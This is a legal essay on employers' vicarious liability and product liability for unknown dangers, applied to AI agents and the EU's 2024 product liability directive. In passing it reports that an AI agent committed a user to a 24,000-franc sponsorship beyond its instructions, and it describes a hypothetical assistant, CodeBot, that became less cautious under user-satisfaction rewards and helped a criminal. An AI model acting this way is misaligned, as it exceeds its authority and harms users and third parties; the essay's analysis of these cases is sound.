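Judge Friendly admitted that the rule in Bushey lacked "sharp contours", and a later case from the same court illustrates the problem. In Taber v. Maine (1995), a Navy serviceman on Guam spent his day off drinking on the base, drove out for food and injured someone on a public road. Judge Calabresi followed Friendly's reasoning and held the government liable, although Friendly had given a street accident as an example of harm outside the rule. The cases can be reconciled, because the serviceman had got drunk on the base, where the Navy tolerated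 drinking and had close control. Calabresi was also following Californian decisions, which already imposed liability broadly. Still, a lawyer who had read only Bushey might well have expected the government to win.

### The children's home

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Bazley v. Curry* (1999) concerned a charity that ran two homes for emotionally troubled children. Its staff did everything a parent would do, including bathing the children and putting them to bed. The charity hired Curry after checking on him and being told he was suitable. He was a paedophile, and he abused the boy who later brought the claim.

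Under the traditional test, an employer is liable for authorised acts and for improper ways of doing them. Justice McLachlin, writing for a unanimous court, thought this test encouraged arguments about wording. She noted that an English court had recently excused a school authority whose teacher abused a pupil on a trip, and had described the abuse without mentioning the teacher's duty to look after the pupil. She looked for a common feature in the earlier cases on employers' liability and found that in each the enterprise had created the risk that led to the wrong.

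The main question was therefore whether the enterprise, and the power it gave the employee, had "materially increased the risk" of the assault. McLachlin listed five factors that may help courts decide cases of deliberate wrongs: the opportunity the job gave for abuse, how far the wrong furthered the employer's aims, the wrong's connection with friction or intimacy inherent in the work, the employee's power over the victim, and the victim's vulnerability. The court held the charity liable and refused to exempt non-profit organisations.

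She distinguished this question from foreseeability in negligence, which concerns the dangers of particular conduct. Quoting the torts scholar John Fleming, she said that this question concerns "the broad risks incident to a whole enterprise". It is also narrower than the but-for test. Any job gives its holder some chance to do wrong, so a "mere opportunity" is not enough.

McLachlin's reasons were compensation and deterrence. An employer can usually pay when an employee cannot, and can spread the cost through insurance and prices. She thought it fair that whoever introduces a risk should bear the losses that risk causes, but making an employer bear unrelated losses would turn it into an "involuntary insurer". She was more hopeful than Friendly about deterrence. A claimant may fail to prove negligence because the harm was not foreseeable, because the employer followed the industry's usual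 standard or because the evidence has disappeared. Liability without proof of carelessness gives the employer a reason to supervise better than negligence law requires. This is plausible for a children's home, which controls who is alone with a child and when, but she offered no evidence that homes had improved their supervision in response.

On the same day, the same judges split four to three in Jacobi v. Griffiths, which concerned a youth club whose programme director had assaulted children. According to the law firm Emond Harnden, the majority found the connection between the club's risk and the assaults too weak. The club offered group recreation, whereas the charity's staff in Bazley had stood in for parents. York University's *Vicarious Liability* suggests that the decisions also differed in approach, since Justice Binnie's majority judgment in Jacobi was closer to the older question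 of whether the employee was still doing his job or had gone "rogue". Canadian courts still disagree about when the connection is close enough. In the New Brunswick Court of Appeal's *Hayes v. The City of Saint John* (2023), the claim about a police officer's abuse rested entirely on vicarious liability, and the trial judge had not found the close connection that Bazley requires.

### Objections in Australia and Britain

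In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the House of Lords approved the Canadian decision in *Bazley v Curry*, according to a British case index. Later courts in Australia and Britain have been less willing to rely on risk as a basis for liability.

In Prince Alfred College v ADC (2016), a former boarder sued an Adelaide school over abuse by a housemaster in 1962. The High Court of Australia held that he had sued too late, but it also gave guidance for other cases. It objected to tests that ask a trial judge what would be fair and just, because the answer may depend on the judge's own values rather than on principle or earlier decisions. It told judges to look at any special role the employer had given the employee, particularly one involving authority, trust or intimacy, and to decide whether that role provided the occasion for the wrong. The High Court left out McLachlin's general question about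 risk, but the features it listed overlap with her factors, so the two courts would often agree about a children's home.

That omission matters in cases such as CCIG Investments v Schokman (2023). A drunken worker at an island resort urinated on a colleague asleep in their shared staff room, causing him to choke and suffer a medical attack. The High Court held that the resort was not vicariously liable because the worker was not doing anything his job required. Friendly would probably have thought drunken accidents characteristic of an enterprise that houses its staff together on an island.

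Two Australian judges, Gummow and Hayne, had earlier questioned the deterrence argument in New South Wales v Lepore (2003). They reasoned that if criminal punishment does not deter an abuser, making the employer pay is unlikely to. They overlooked the employer's own power to prevent abuse, which was McLachlin's point.

In WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants (2020), an auditor with a grudge against his employer published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He had kept a copy of data that he had been given to send to outside accountants as part of his job. The lower courts held the supermarket liable, partly because an unbroken chain of events connected his task with the publication. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Reed rejected that reasoning. He held that publishing the data was not part of the auditor's job, and that an employer is not liable merely because a job gives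 an employee the opportunity to do wrong. It also mattered that the auditor was pursuing a vendetta rather than his employer's business.

In Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB (2023), the Supreme Court held that the organisation was not liable for an elder's rape of a member of his congregation at his home. She might never have been in that position if he had not been an elder, but that but-for link was not a close enough connection, and he was not doing an elder's work at the time. Lord Burrows added that an organisation's greater ability to pay does not justify extending its liability.

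McLachlin had also said that a mere opportunity is not enough, so the British objections apply mainly to loose versions of her test. The real disagreement is over how much an employee's private purpose matters. In Britain it counts heavily against liability outside the sexual abuse cases, while in Canada it is one factor among several. Giving one auditor everyone's payroll details arguably did materially increase the risk of a leak, but a Canadian court might still have hesitated to hold the employer liable because the auditor was trying to harm the employer.

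### Who would be the employer of an AI agent

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes treating an AI agent as a subordinate and making its "principal" liable for the harm the agent does, partly because the agent has no money of its own. The principal is whoever can most affect the agent's behaviour by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. Lior expects this to be the developer at first, and increasingly the operator or owner as agents become common. If several companies share control, an injured person could recover the whole loss from any of them.

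Courts have already had to decide who is liable for a shared worker. In Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The hirer could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held the board responsible. A hospital that uses a prescription checker is in much the same position as that hirer if the developer retrains the checker every month. Continuous updating may therefore slow the shift of liability towards operators that Lior expects. If a factory retrains its own inspection software, it controls how the software works and is the more natural principal.

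In Bushey, however, Friendly did not base liability on control. He made the government pay even though the dock's owner could probably have prevented the accident more easily. A court that looks for the business whose typical risks include prescription errors will find both the hospital and the developer. Joint liability would protect the patient, but they would still need a rule for dividing the damages between them. Yao (2026) similarly argues in *Acting with AI* that the foreseeability of AI failures may establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but that it does not show how to divide fault between the user and the developer.

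A more basic objection is that vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a tort. Software cannot owe anyone a duty, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Lior relies on Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), in which a tribunal made the airline honour a discount that its chatbot had promised. But the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for its own statement, not a subordinate's.

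Courts could fill the gap by judging the software's output as they would a person's. If a competent pharmacist would have noticed the dangerous combination of drugs, the software's failure to flag it would count as the wrong for which the principal pays. Without such a standard, a hospital would pay for every injury its software causes but only for the careless mistakes of its staff, which would discourage the hospital from using software that is safer than people.

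This approach avoids one difficulty of the risk-increase test. A patient injured by a missed drug interaction may fail that test if the hospital's software misses fewer interactions than pharmacists working alone. Employers do not escape liability in this way. A delivery company is liable when its driver carelessly hits someone, even if the driver is much safer than the previous one. The charity in Bazley might have shown that children were safer in its homes than where they had lived before, but the court did not treat that as relevant. An enterprise risk is a danger typical of the activity, whether or not the activity makes people safer overall.

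### Whether learned behaviour is the agent's own affair

Employers are not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", an errand of the employee's own. Lior argues that an AI agent has "no frolics to engage in", because it exists only to carry out the tasks its makers gave it, even if it does so in a misaligned way. Everything it does would then fall within the scope of the principal's liability.

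Yao disagrees, arguing that an agent that changes its intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user has left any plan the user could be said to have endorsed. Yao compares this "autonomous drift" to an employee's frolic and pairs it with strict product liability, so the developer may still be liable when the user is not. For agents that choose their own way of carrying out a broad instruction, Yao draws on the law on independent contractors, under which the hirer is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs. In one example, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. His instructions covered contacting the organisers but not committing him to the payment.

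Lior is right that software has no private life. A sailor's jealousy has nothing to do with the Coast Guard, but an agent's harmful behaviour comes from its design, training and use. That supports holding somebody in the business responsible, but not necessarily every company in it. A deployer that had no say in the retraining has a much better claim to be excused than the developer that ordered it. Yao notes that California's AB 316 prevents defendants from relying on a system's autonomy as a defence in itself, so even that deployer must frame its argument carefully there.

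Behaviour learned from users should usually fall within the developer's enterprise risk. CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, became less cautious because its developer rewarded it for satisfying users. The developer chose that reward for commercial reasons, so CodeBot's loss of caution furthered the developer's aims, which is one of McLachlin's factors. Her factors about power and vulnerability would also count against a company that let such a system act on hospital records without approval. As in Bushey, the claimant would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the particular behaviour the system learned.

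Deliberate mistreatment by outsiders is a harder case. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had induced it to post racist messages. A company that now lets the public teach its system should expect some people to teach it badly on purpose, so such sabotage looks typical of the enterprise. But if a criminal breaks into the developer's computers and alters the training data, the developer can argue that any business with computers faces that risk. That argument would be weaker if learning from a constant stream of new data had made the alteration easier to carry out or harder to notice.

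## Beshada v. Johns-Manville and dangers unknown at the time of sale

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable even though nobody did anything wrong, whereas an employer who was not careless is liable only if an employee has committed a wrong. In America the claimant must show that the product had a defect when it left the manufacturer's control and that the defect injured a reasonably foreseeable user. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, a bad design or a missing warning. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability’s Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) explains that judges moved towards this rule partly because they thought manufacturers were best placed to bear and spread the losses connected with their profits. Even so, courts have mostly avoided making manufacturers pay for every injury. For designs and warnings, many courts weigh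 the product's risks against its benefits, much as they do in negligence.

A danger that nobody knew about when a product was sold may be common knowledge by the trial, so a court that weighs the product's risks must decide whether to use the knowledge available at the sale or at the trial. A manufacturer that raises the state-of-the-art defence, which European lawyers call the development-risk defence, argues that nobody could have discovered the danger with the knowledge available at the time of sale.

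### The asbestos makers' defence

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, 59 workers or their survivors sued companies that had made or distributed asbestos products. Some of the exposure went back to the 1930s, and the workers said the products carried no warning before the 1960s. The companies replied that until the 1960s doctors had thought asbestos dangerous only in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. A Texas judge had already concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The workers had asked the New Jersey court to strike out the companies' defence before any trial, so the court assumed that the companies' account was true and considered only whether it would excuse them.

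The court rejected the defence that the danger was unknown at the time of sale. Its earlier decisions had adopted a test proposed by the torts scholar John Wade, under which a court assumes that the manufacturer knew of the danger and asks whether selling the product would then have been careless. The companies wanted the court to assume only the knowledge that existed at the time of sale. Justice Pashman answered that this was a negligence defence. It explained why the companies were not to blame, but the products were unsafe whether or not anyone was to blame. A warning would have made them safer at almost no cost, as a seat belt makes a car safer. Following another scholar, Page Keeton, Pashman also asked why a company that must pay for a danger only a genius could have discovered should escape paying for an equally serious one that nobody could have discovered.

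Pashman then gave three policy reasons. One was that manufacturers can insure against injuries and include the cost in their prices. The companies objected that nobody can price an unknown danger. Pashman saw some truth in this, but pointed out that the objection applies equally to dangers a manufacturer could have discovered but missed, and strict liability already made manufacturers pay for those.

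Pashman's second reason was that scientific knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on studying its own products, though the companies had treated it as outside their control. He argued that making manufacturers pay for dangers they fail to discover would therefore give them a reason "to invest more actively in safety research". He cited no evidence that it would, and a 1982 ruling could not change what asbestos companies had spent on research in 1940. Any benefit had to come from manufacturers who expected the courts to treat them the same way later.

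The third reason was that it is difficult to prove what people could have known. Experts in the history of science would have to speculate about which discoveries were possible in a given year. If the industry had spent too little on research, the experts would also have to work out what it would have discovered by spending the proper amount. Pashman doubted that juries could even understand the question.

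### Grey teeth and the burden of proof

The New Jersey Supreme Court soon retreated from its *Beshada* ruling in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her permanent teeth came through grey. The manufacturer did not add a warning about tooth discoloration until December 1963. It argued that nobody had known of the effect earlier, and the jury found in its favour.

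Feldman's expert listed scientific papers on this family of antibiotics going back to 1956. A 1959 paper reported dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children who had received massive doses for cystic fibrosis. The company's expert answered that ordinary doses were different, and that Declomycin had gone on sale only in 1959, too recently for anyone to have seen its effect on permanent teeth. But in November 1962 the company proposed to the drug regulator a warning for all its products of this type. The regulator at first told the company to leave Declomycin out of the warning, for lack of evidence. Eight doctors then complained about stained teeth.

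The court ordered a new trial and held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about from information reasonably available to it. Such information includes complaints from doctors and consumers as well as published research. The court accepted that this makes strict liability for missing warnings almost the same as negligence, except that the manufacturer has to prove that the information was not reasonably available. The court reasoned that the manufacturer is the expert, often tests its own products and sells them for profit. The manufacturer must also warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale.

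The New Jersey Supreme Court did not overrule Beshada, but restricted it to the circumstances of that case. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) describe the court as having "quickly and substantially limited" its own decision. The rule survived only for asbestos. A short order in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1984) confirmed that Beshada still applied to all pending asbestos cases, and the court was still citing its rejection of the defence in 2020. The rule has limits even in asbestos cases. In 1994 the court corrected lower courts that had treated every asbestos product without a warning as automatically defective.

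### The Third Restatement and Vassallo

Most other states took the same position as *Feldman*. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), also an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court limited the duty to warn to known or knowable risks and allowed manufacturers to present evidence about the state of the art. Under section 2(c) of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement (Third) on product liability, a product is defective for lack of a warning only if a reasonable warning could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm". The commentary explains that nobody can warn specifically about an unforeseeable risk. It also requires reasonable testing before sale and treats the seller as knowing whatever such testing would have revealed.

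Massachusetts adopted this position the same year, when its Supreme Judicial Court decided *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998). Florence Vassallo had received silicone breast implants in 1977. Surgeons removed them in 1993 and found that one had ruptured and that she had severe permanent scarring. Her experts also blamed the silicone for an immune disease, although no epidemiological study had definitively established such a link. The manufacturer had received 129 complaints of ruptures in 1976 alone. Its silicone gel had failed a ninety-day toxicity test, which the company apparently never repeated, and its president had rejected a fuller warning.

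The jury found the manufacturer negligent, which was enough to uphold the award. The judges nevertheless used the case to change the state's rule on strict liability, which had relied partly on Beshada. They reasoned that the law should encourage conduct people are capable of, and that nobody can warn about an unknowable danger. A manufacturer in Massachusetts must now meet the standard of an expert in its field and continue to warn of risks discovered after the sale.

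The Massachusetts judges cited the Institute's count of four states that judged warnings by hindsight: Hawaii, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington. Their 1998 decision took Massachusetts off that list, and some of the other three may have changed their rules since. At least three jurisdictions, Colorado, Louisiana and New Jersey, had already abandoned hindsight, though New Jersey still used it for asbestos.

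### When hindsight pays for research

Pashman's argument about research and the Massachusetts judges' answer both concern incentives. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines those incentives for a manufacturer that must design a new product before it knows whether the product is harmful. If the product harms people, a court deciding whether the design was unreasonably dangerous may use information that came only from years of use, as courts did with asbestos.

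The following figures are invented and are not Ben-Shahar's, but they show what is at stake in that situation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product has a hidden danger, which would cause $100 million of harm. A safer design would remove the danger but costs $20 million. A $2 million test would reveal whether the danger exists. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| The company's choice | Total cost, including harm to victims | Company's cost under hindsight | Company's cost if the law excuses unknown dangers |
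|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sell without testing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Use the safer design at once | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Test, then redesign only if necessary | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Testing is best for everyone together, since it costs $2 million plus a 10% chance of spending another $20 million. Under hindsight it is also cheapest for the company. If the law excuses unknown dangers, the company does better by not looking. More generally, when a safer design is too expensive to adopt as a mere precaution, testing is worthwhile if

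r + p × c < p × H

where r is the cost of the test, p the chance that the danger exists, c the cost of the safer design and H the harm.

The Third Restatement's rule on testing addresses this. A company that skips the $2 million test is liable if a court can see that the test was worth doing, so the company will prefer to test. Liability based on hindsight therefore improves research mainly where courts cannot tell which tests a company should have run. This is likely for a new technology, because the company may be the only party that knows what tests are possible.

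If no test could reveal the danger, liability based on hindsight does not improve the design in this example, because the company would rather face an expected $10 million in damages than spend $20 million on a precaution that is probably unnecessary. Liability may still raise the product's price and shift some buyers to safer products. Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, regards this effect as one of the better economic arguments for strict liability.

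Hindsight can also lead a company to spend too much. Suppose no test exists, and the only available fix costs $9 million and would reduce the harm from $100 million to $20 million. Before anyone knows whether the danger exists, the fix prevents an expected $8 million of harm (10% of $80 million), so it isn't worth buying. By the time of trial, everyone knows the danger was real and that a $9 million fix would have prevented $80 million of harm, so the court will find the design unreasonable without it. The company therefore buys the fix for $9 million, because skipping it would mean an expected $10 million in damages.

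The distortion arises because a company with a reasonable design does not pay for the remaining $20 million of harm. If it had to pay for all harm regardless of the design, the fix would cost it $11 million in total, and it would sensibly choose not to make it.

These calculations also assume that victims will find out what injured them. *Choosing Ignorance*, a 1997 article in the Cornell Law Review, argues that a manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, because neither plaintiffs nor government programmes are likely to do it instead. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds that strict liability can lead companies to do too much secret testing, so that they can withdraw a harmful product before the public notices, or too little, because they fear a whistle-blower will leak the results.

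### Who learns first

The fairness objection to Beshada is that it makes a company pay for failing to do the impossible. Pashman replied that he was not judging what the companies should have done, only deciding that they should bear the loss rather than the people they had made ill. But a company's profit from a product does not by itself rule out other parties who could fairly pay. *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a critical blog series by Schachtman Law, points out that 57 of the 59 workers were exposed to asbestos while working for three large, sophisticated employers.

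A better reply is that manufacturers are usually the first to learn of a danger, so a company that claims ignorance may well have known. The cases give this some support, since none of the three included a finding that the danger had been undiscoverable. In Beshada the court only assumed that the danger was unknowable. In Feldman it found overwhelming evidence that the company knew by the end of 1962, a year before it warned anyone. In Vassallo the jury appears to have found that the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of risks it left out of its warnings.

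Some manufacturers do persuade juries of their innocence, though. Schachtman Law describes a New Jersey asbestos case in which the plaintiff gave up the benefit of Beshada to seek punitive damages, and the jury found for the manufacturer. Manufacturers probably know more than they admit, which is a good reason to make them prove their ignorance, as Feldman did, but a weaker reason to make them pay once they have proved it.

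As a middle course, the law professor Page argued for strict liability for dangers inherent in a type of product and unknown at the time of sale, but only as a "modest incentive" to improve safety. The court in Feldman cited Page among Beshada's critics.

### A product that changes after sale

Pashman's argument about research applies well to AI systems that keep learning. Developers do much of the testing of their own models, so what anyone could have known about a failure depends heavily on how much the developer chose to spend on testing. Developers also hold the logs and receive the complaints. Feldman's rule on the burden of proof would therefore suit AI developers at least as well as it suits drug companies.

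Asbestos, however, was as dangerous on the day of sale as it was forty years later, and only knowledge of the danger was missing. Suppose a hospital's prescription checker learns, six months after release, to ignore a dangerous combination of drugs. It did not have this fault when it was sold, so under Wade's test there is no specific danger that the court can assume the developer knew about. An injured patient could argue that the learning method was itself defective because it was prone to produce such faults. Or the patient could argue that each update is a new product, to be judged by what the developer knew or could have known when it supplied the update. This second argument is natural if the developer retrains the system, but much less so if the hospital does.

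The asbestos companies also had no way to alter insulation they had already sold. By the time they could have sent a warning, many workers had breathed in the dust. The developer of a hosted system, by contrast, may notice a fault within weeks and can restore an earlier version in hours. The duty to warn customers after the sale, which both Feldman and Vassallo kept, would be a poor substitute for that repair. A developer should also gain little from telling customers at the outset that its system may change in unexpected ways, because, as the court in Feldman observed, a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing".

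Because the developer can act so quickly, the choice between hindsight and foresight affects fewer injuries. Suppose the checker handles a million prescriptions a week, the new fault injures two patients per million prescriptions, and reasonable monitoring would detect it after four weeks. Eight patients are injured before the developer should have known about the fault. The developer must pay all eight under Beshada's rule but none under Feldman's. Under both rules, it is liable if it fails to act once it should have known.

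Liability for the eight injuries still affects how much the developer will spend on monitoring. If better monitoring could find the fault after two weeks, the developer would avoid paying for four of the injuries under a hindsight rule. Under a foresight rule, it would save nothing by monitoring more than a court considers reasonable.

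## The EU's 2024 directive and products that continue to learn

European law, like the law in most American states, lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered a danger. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps that defence but restricts manufacturers' defences for products they can still alter after sale. It applies to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text provided. A 1985 directive still governs products sold before then.

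A directive sets the results that member states' laws must achieve, and on most points those laws may not be stricter or more lenient than this one. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The 2024 directive says that it is, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats a company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the software's defects.

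Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work, or for data used even partly for work. A patient injured by a hospital's prescription checker could therefore claim, but the hospital whose records CodeBot helped a criminal to destroy would have to sue under some other law.

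### Learning and the definition of a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after sale. According to the preamble, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A preamble is not binding in itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

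When a product develops a fault by learning after sale, American claimants have no specific danger to point to at the time of sale. The directive helps with this problem because a European court can treat the lack of limits on learning, which existed from the start, as the defect.

Foreseeability still matters in part, because the court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including some misuse, such as children's behaviour around machinery. But the definition of a defect does not depend on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen what the product would learn. A general warning gives manufacturers little protection, because the preamble rules out escaping liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Developers have some protection when they improve a product, because a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

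Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, also from 2024, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, if a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, the data it later learns from will include none of them succeeding in the job, so its rejections can reinforce the error.

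Breaking such a rule can affect liability, because a court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". This condition resembles the one in the English case of the sheep washed overboard, where the shipowner had broken a rule meant to prevent disease. A manufacturer could argue that the rule on feedback loops is meant to prevent discrimination, not physical injury. The claimant could answer that the rule belongs to an article on accuracy and robustness, which also protect people from physical harm. The argument may have to wait, because Stanciuc (*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026) reports that an amending package has delayed a core part of the Act.

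### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile this evidence in an understandable form. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

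This disclosure rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. A developer that never logged what its system learned has no logs to disclose, so it does not trigger this presumption. But if another law requires the product to keep logs, the preamble treats their absence as a breach of a safety requirement, which leads to the same presumption. An obvious malfunction also leads to it, such as the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use.

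Article 10 also contains two presumptions about causation. Under one of them, the court must presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typical of such defects. Calabresi reasoned similarly about the overdose in *Zuchowicz*.

The other presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

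The directive does not define "likely". According to the preamble, national courts often require a high degree of probability, and the change could be large in those countries. In Ireland, where a claimant ordinarily needs to show only that something is more probable than not, it will make little difference unless "likely" means less than that. If testing put the chance that a faulty update caused an injury at one in three, that might be enough under a generous reading of the word, but the courts will have to decide. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, and causation remains the issue, whereas under the *Fairchild* exception proof of added risk could replace proof of causation.

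### Defences while the manufacturer keeps control

Article 11 lists the defences, which the manufacturer has to prove. One is that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Another is that the defect probably did not exist when it did so. Under the 1985 directive, the second defence was promising for the maker of a system that learned its dangerous behaviour after release.

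The new directive removes the defence that a defect probably did not exist when the product was placed on the market, where the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, and these are within the manufacturer's control. The preamble includes "machine-learning algorithms" among the possible sources of such defects. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Most developers of AI systems keep that ability, so they will be unable to use this defence.

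A company that sold a learning product and gave up any means of updating it might regain the defence, which would give companies an unfortunate incentive to design products that nobody can repair. The claimant could still argue that the product already had a tendency to learn dangerous things when it was sold, and other EU laws may require the company to provide updates.

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A hospital that retrained its own prescription checker without the developer's involvement could therefore count as the manufacturer of the retrained checker.

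According to the preamble, a system's continuous learning can itself be a substantial modification. The product then counts as newly supplied on the day of the change, and a new ten-year limit on claims begins. A system released in 2025 could arguably come under the new directive this way. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial only if it makes the product more dangerous or creates a different hazard. It must also change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. Oddly, a developer that predicted the change in that assessment may therefore keep the original ten-year limit.

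### The development-risk defence in court

The development-risk defence, which the court in Beshada refused the asbestos makers, fits slightly awkwardly into European law. According to the judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, discussion of the 1985 directive began in light of the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that injured unborn children. Yet the maker of another such drug would be an obvious candidate to use the defence.

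Britain's version excused a producer if makers of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But the court also explained that a producer's proof must be judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, not what the producer knew or what its industry normally did.

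The judges added the qualification that the knowledge must have been accessible. Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court as Advocate General, had given the example of a Manchurian researcher whose findings appear only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could not be expected to know of them.

AI researchers post most of their findings online, where developers anywhere can read them the same day. One paper describing a failure may therefore be enough to defeat the defence for every developer. Unpublished work is a harder case. A developer can hardly argue that its own test results were inaccessible, but a rival's secret results presumably do not count against it.

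The new directive also extends the relevant period, referring to knowledge at the time of sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. The preamble does not settle the point, because one passage mentions only the period of control and a later one repeats both alternatives. If only the period of control counts, the defence fails when the danger becomes discoverable while the manufacturer can still send an update. This stricter reading makes better sense, because the change was meant to hold manufacturers responsible for products they still control.

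### Infected blood and the single undetectable defect

The best-known English decision on the defence is the Queen's Bench Division's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C through transfusions or blood products from March 1988 onwards. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period they could not tell which, at first because nobody had identified the virus and then because no test existed. The blood authorities still had to supply hospitals.

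Mr Justice Burton found the blood defective because the public had received no warning and was entitled to expect clean blood. It did not matter whether the authorities could have avoided the infection. He also rejected the development-risk defence, which in his view protects producers from liability for unknown dangers. A producer that knows of a danger and keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, he reasoned, even if nobody can find the defect in a particular bag.

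Burton accepted that the defence could cover an occasional faulty item, but only until the problem became known. He also made findings in case he was wrong about the law, and thought the infection had been discoverable in individual donations from March 1990. The government did not appeal because, according to Hansard (2001), it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

This was one trial judge's decision, and it does not bind courts in the EU. In later cases about artificial hips, English judges doubted that the avoidability of a danger is always irrelevant to whether a product is defective. Those doubts do not affect Burton's reading of the defence, which fits well with the European court's emphasis on objective knowledge.

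### Knowing that a system may learn something harmful

If a developer admits that it knew its system might learn something harmful, but says that nobody could have known what, the claimant will compare this with the blood case. The claimant will argue that the developer knew some copies would go wrong, could not tell which, and sold them all.

The comparison is imperfect because doctors did not know which bag carried the infection but knew what illness it would cause, whereas the developer did not know what the fault would be. If a vague awareness that something might go wrong were enough to defeat the defence, it would hardly ever succeed, since every drug company knows that a new drug may have unexpected side effects, and the EU would not have kept a defence that it meant to be useless.

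On the other hand, doctors knew of the danger before anyone had identified the virus. If people have already seen AI systems learn a certain kind of bad behaviour, a developer should not escape liability merely because nobody understands how they learn it. In *Doughty*, by contrast, molten salt erupted because of a reaction in the cover that nobody had known was possible.

The bare admission therefore probably does not fall under Burton's ruling, but somewhat more specific knowledge does. Once researchers have reported that assistants rewarded for pleasing users refuse fewer dangerous requests, a developer whose assistant does so is in the same position as the blood authorities, even though nobody could have predicted which request or which criminal would be involved. In cases between these two, the court must decide how broadly to describe the danger, as it does under the foreseeability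 test.

The claimant may be able to avoid the problem by describing the defect as a design that puts no effective limits on what the system can learn. An expert could have discovered that defect before the first sale. The preamble's remark about designing software to prevent hazardous behaviour supports this approach. The defence would then rarely apply to learning systems, except where nobody could have known that a limit was necessary.

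### National laws

Article 18 lets states depart from the development-risk defence. A state may keep an existing rule that makes manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may also introduce a new rule of this kind, but only for specific categories of product, and the rule must serve the public interest and be proportionate to that aim. The state must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A state could presumably introduce such a rule for AI systems that continue to learn.

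Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists no departures that concern AI. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for easing the claimant's burden of proof, though the directive may not allow this.

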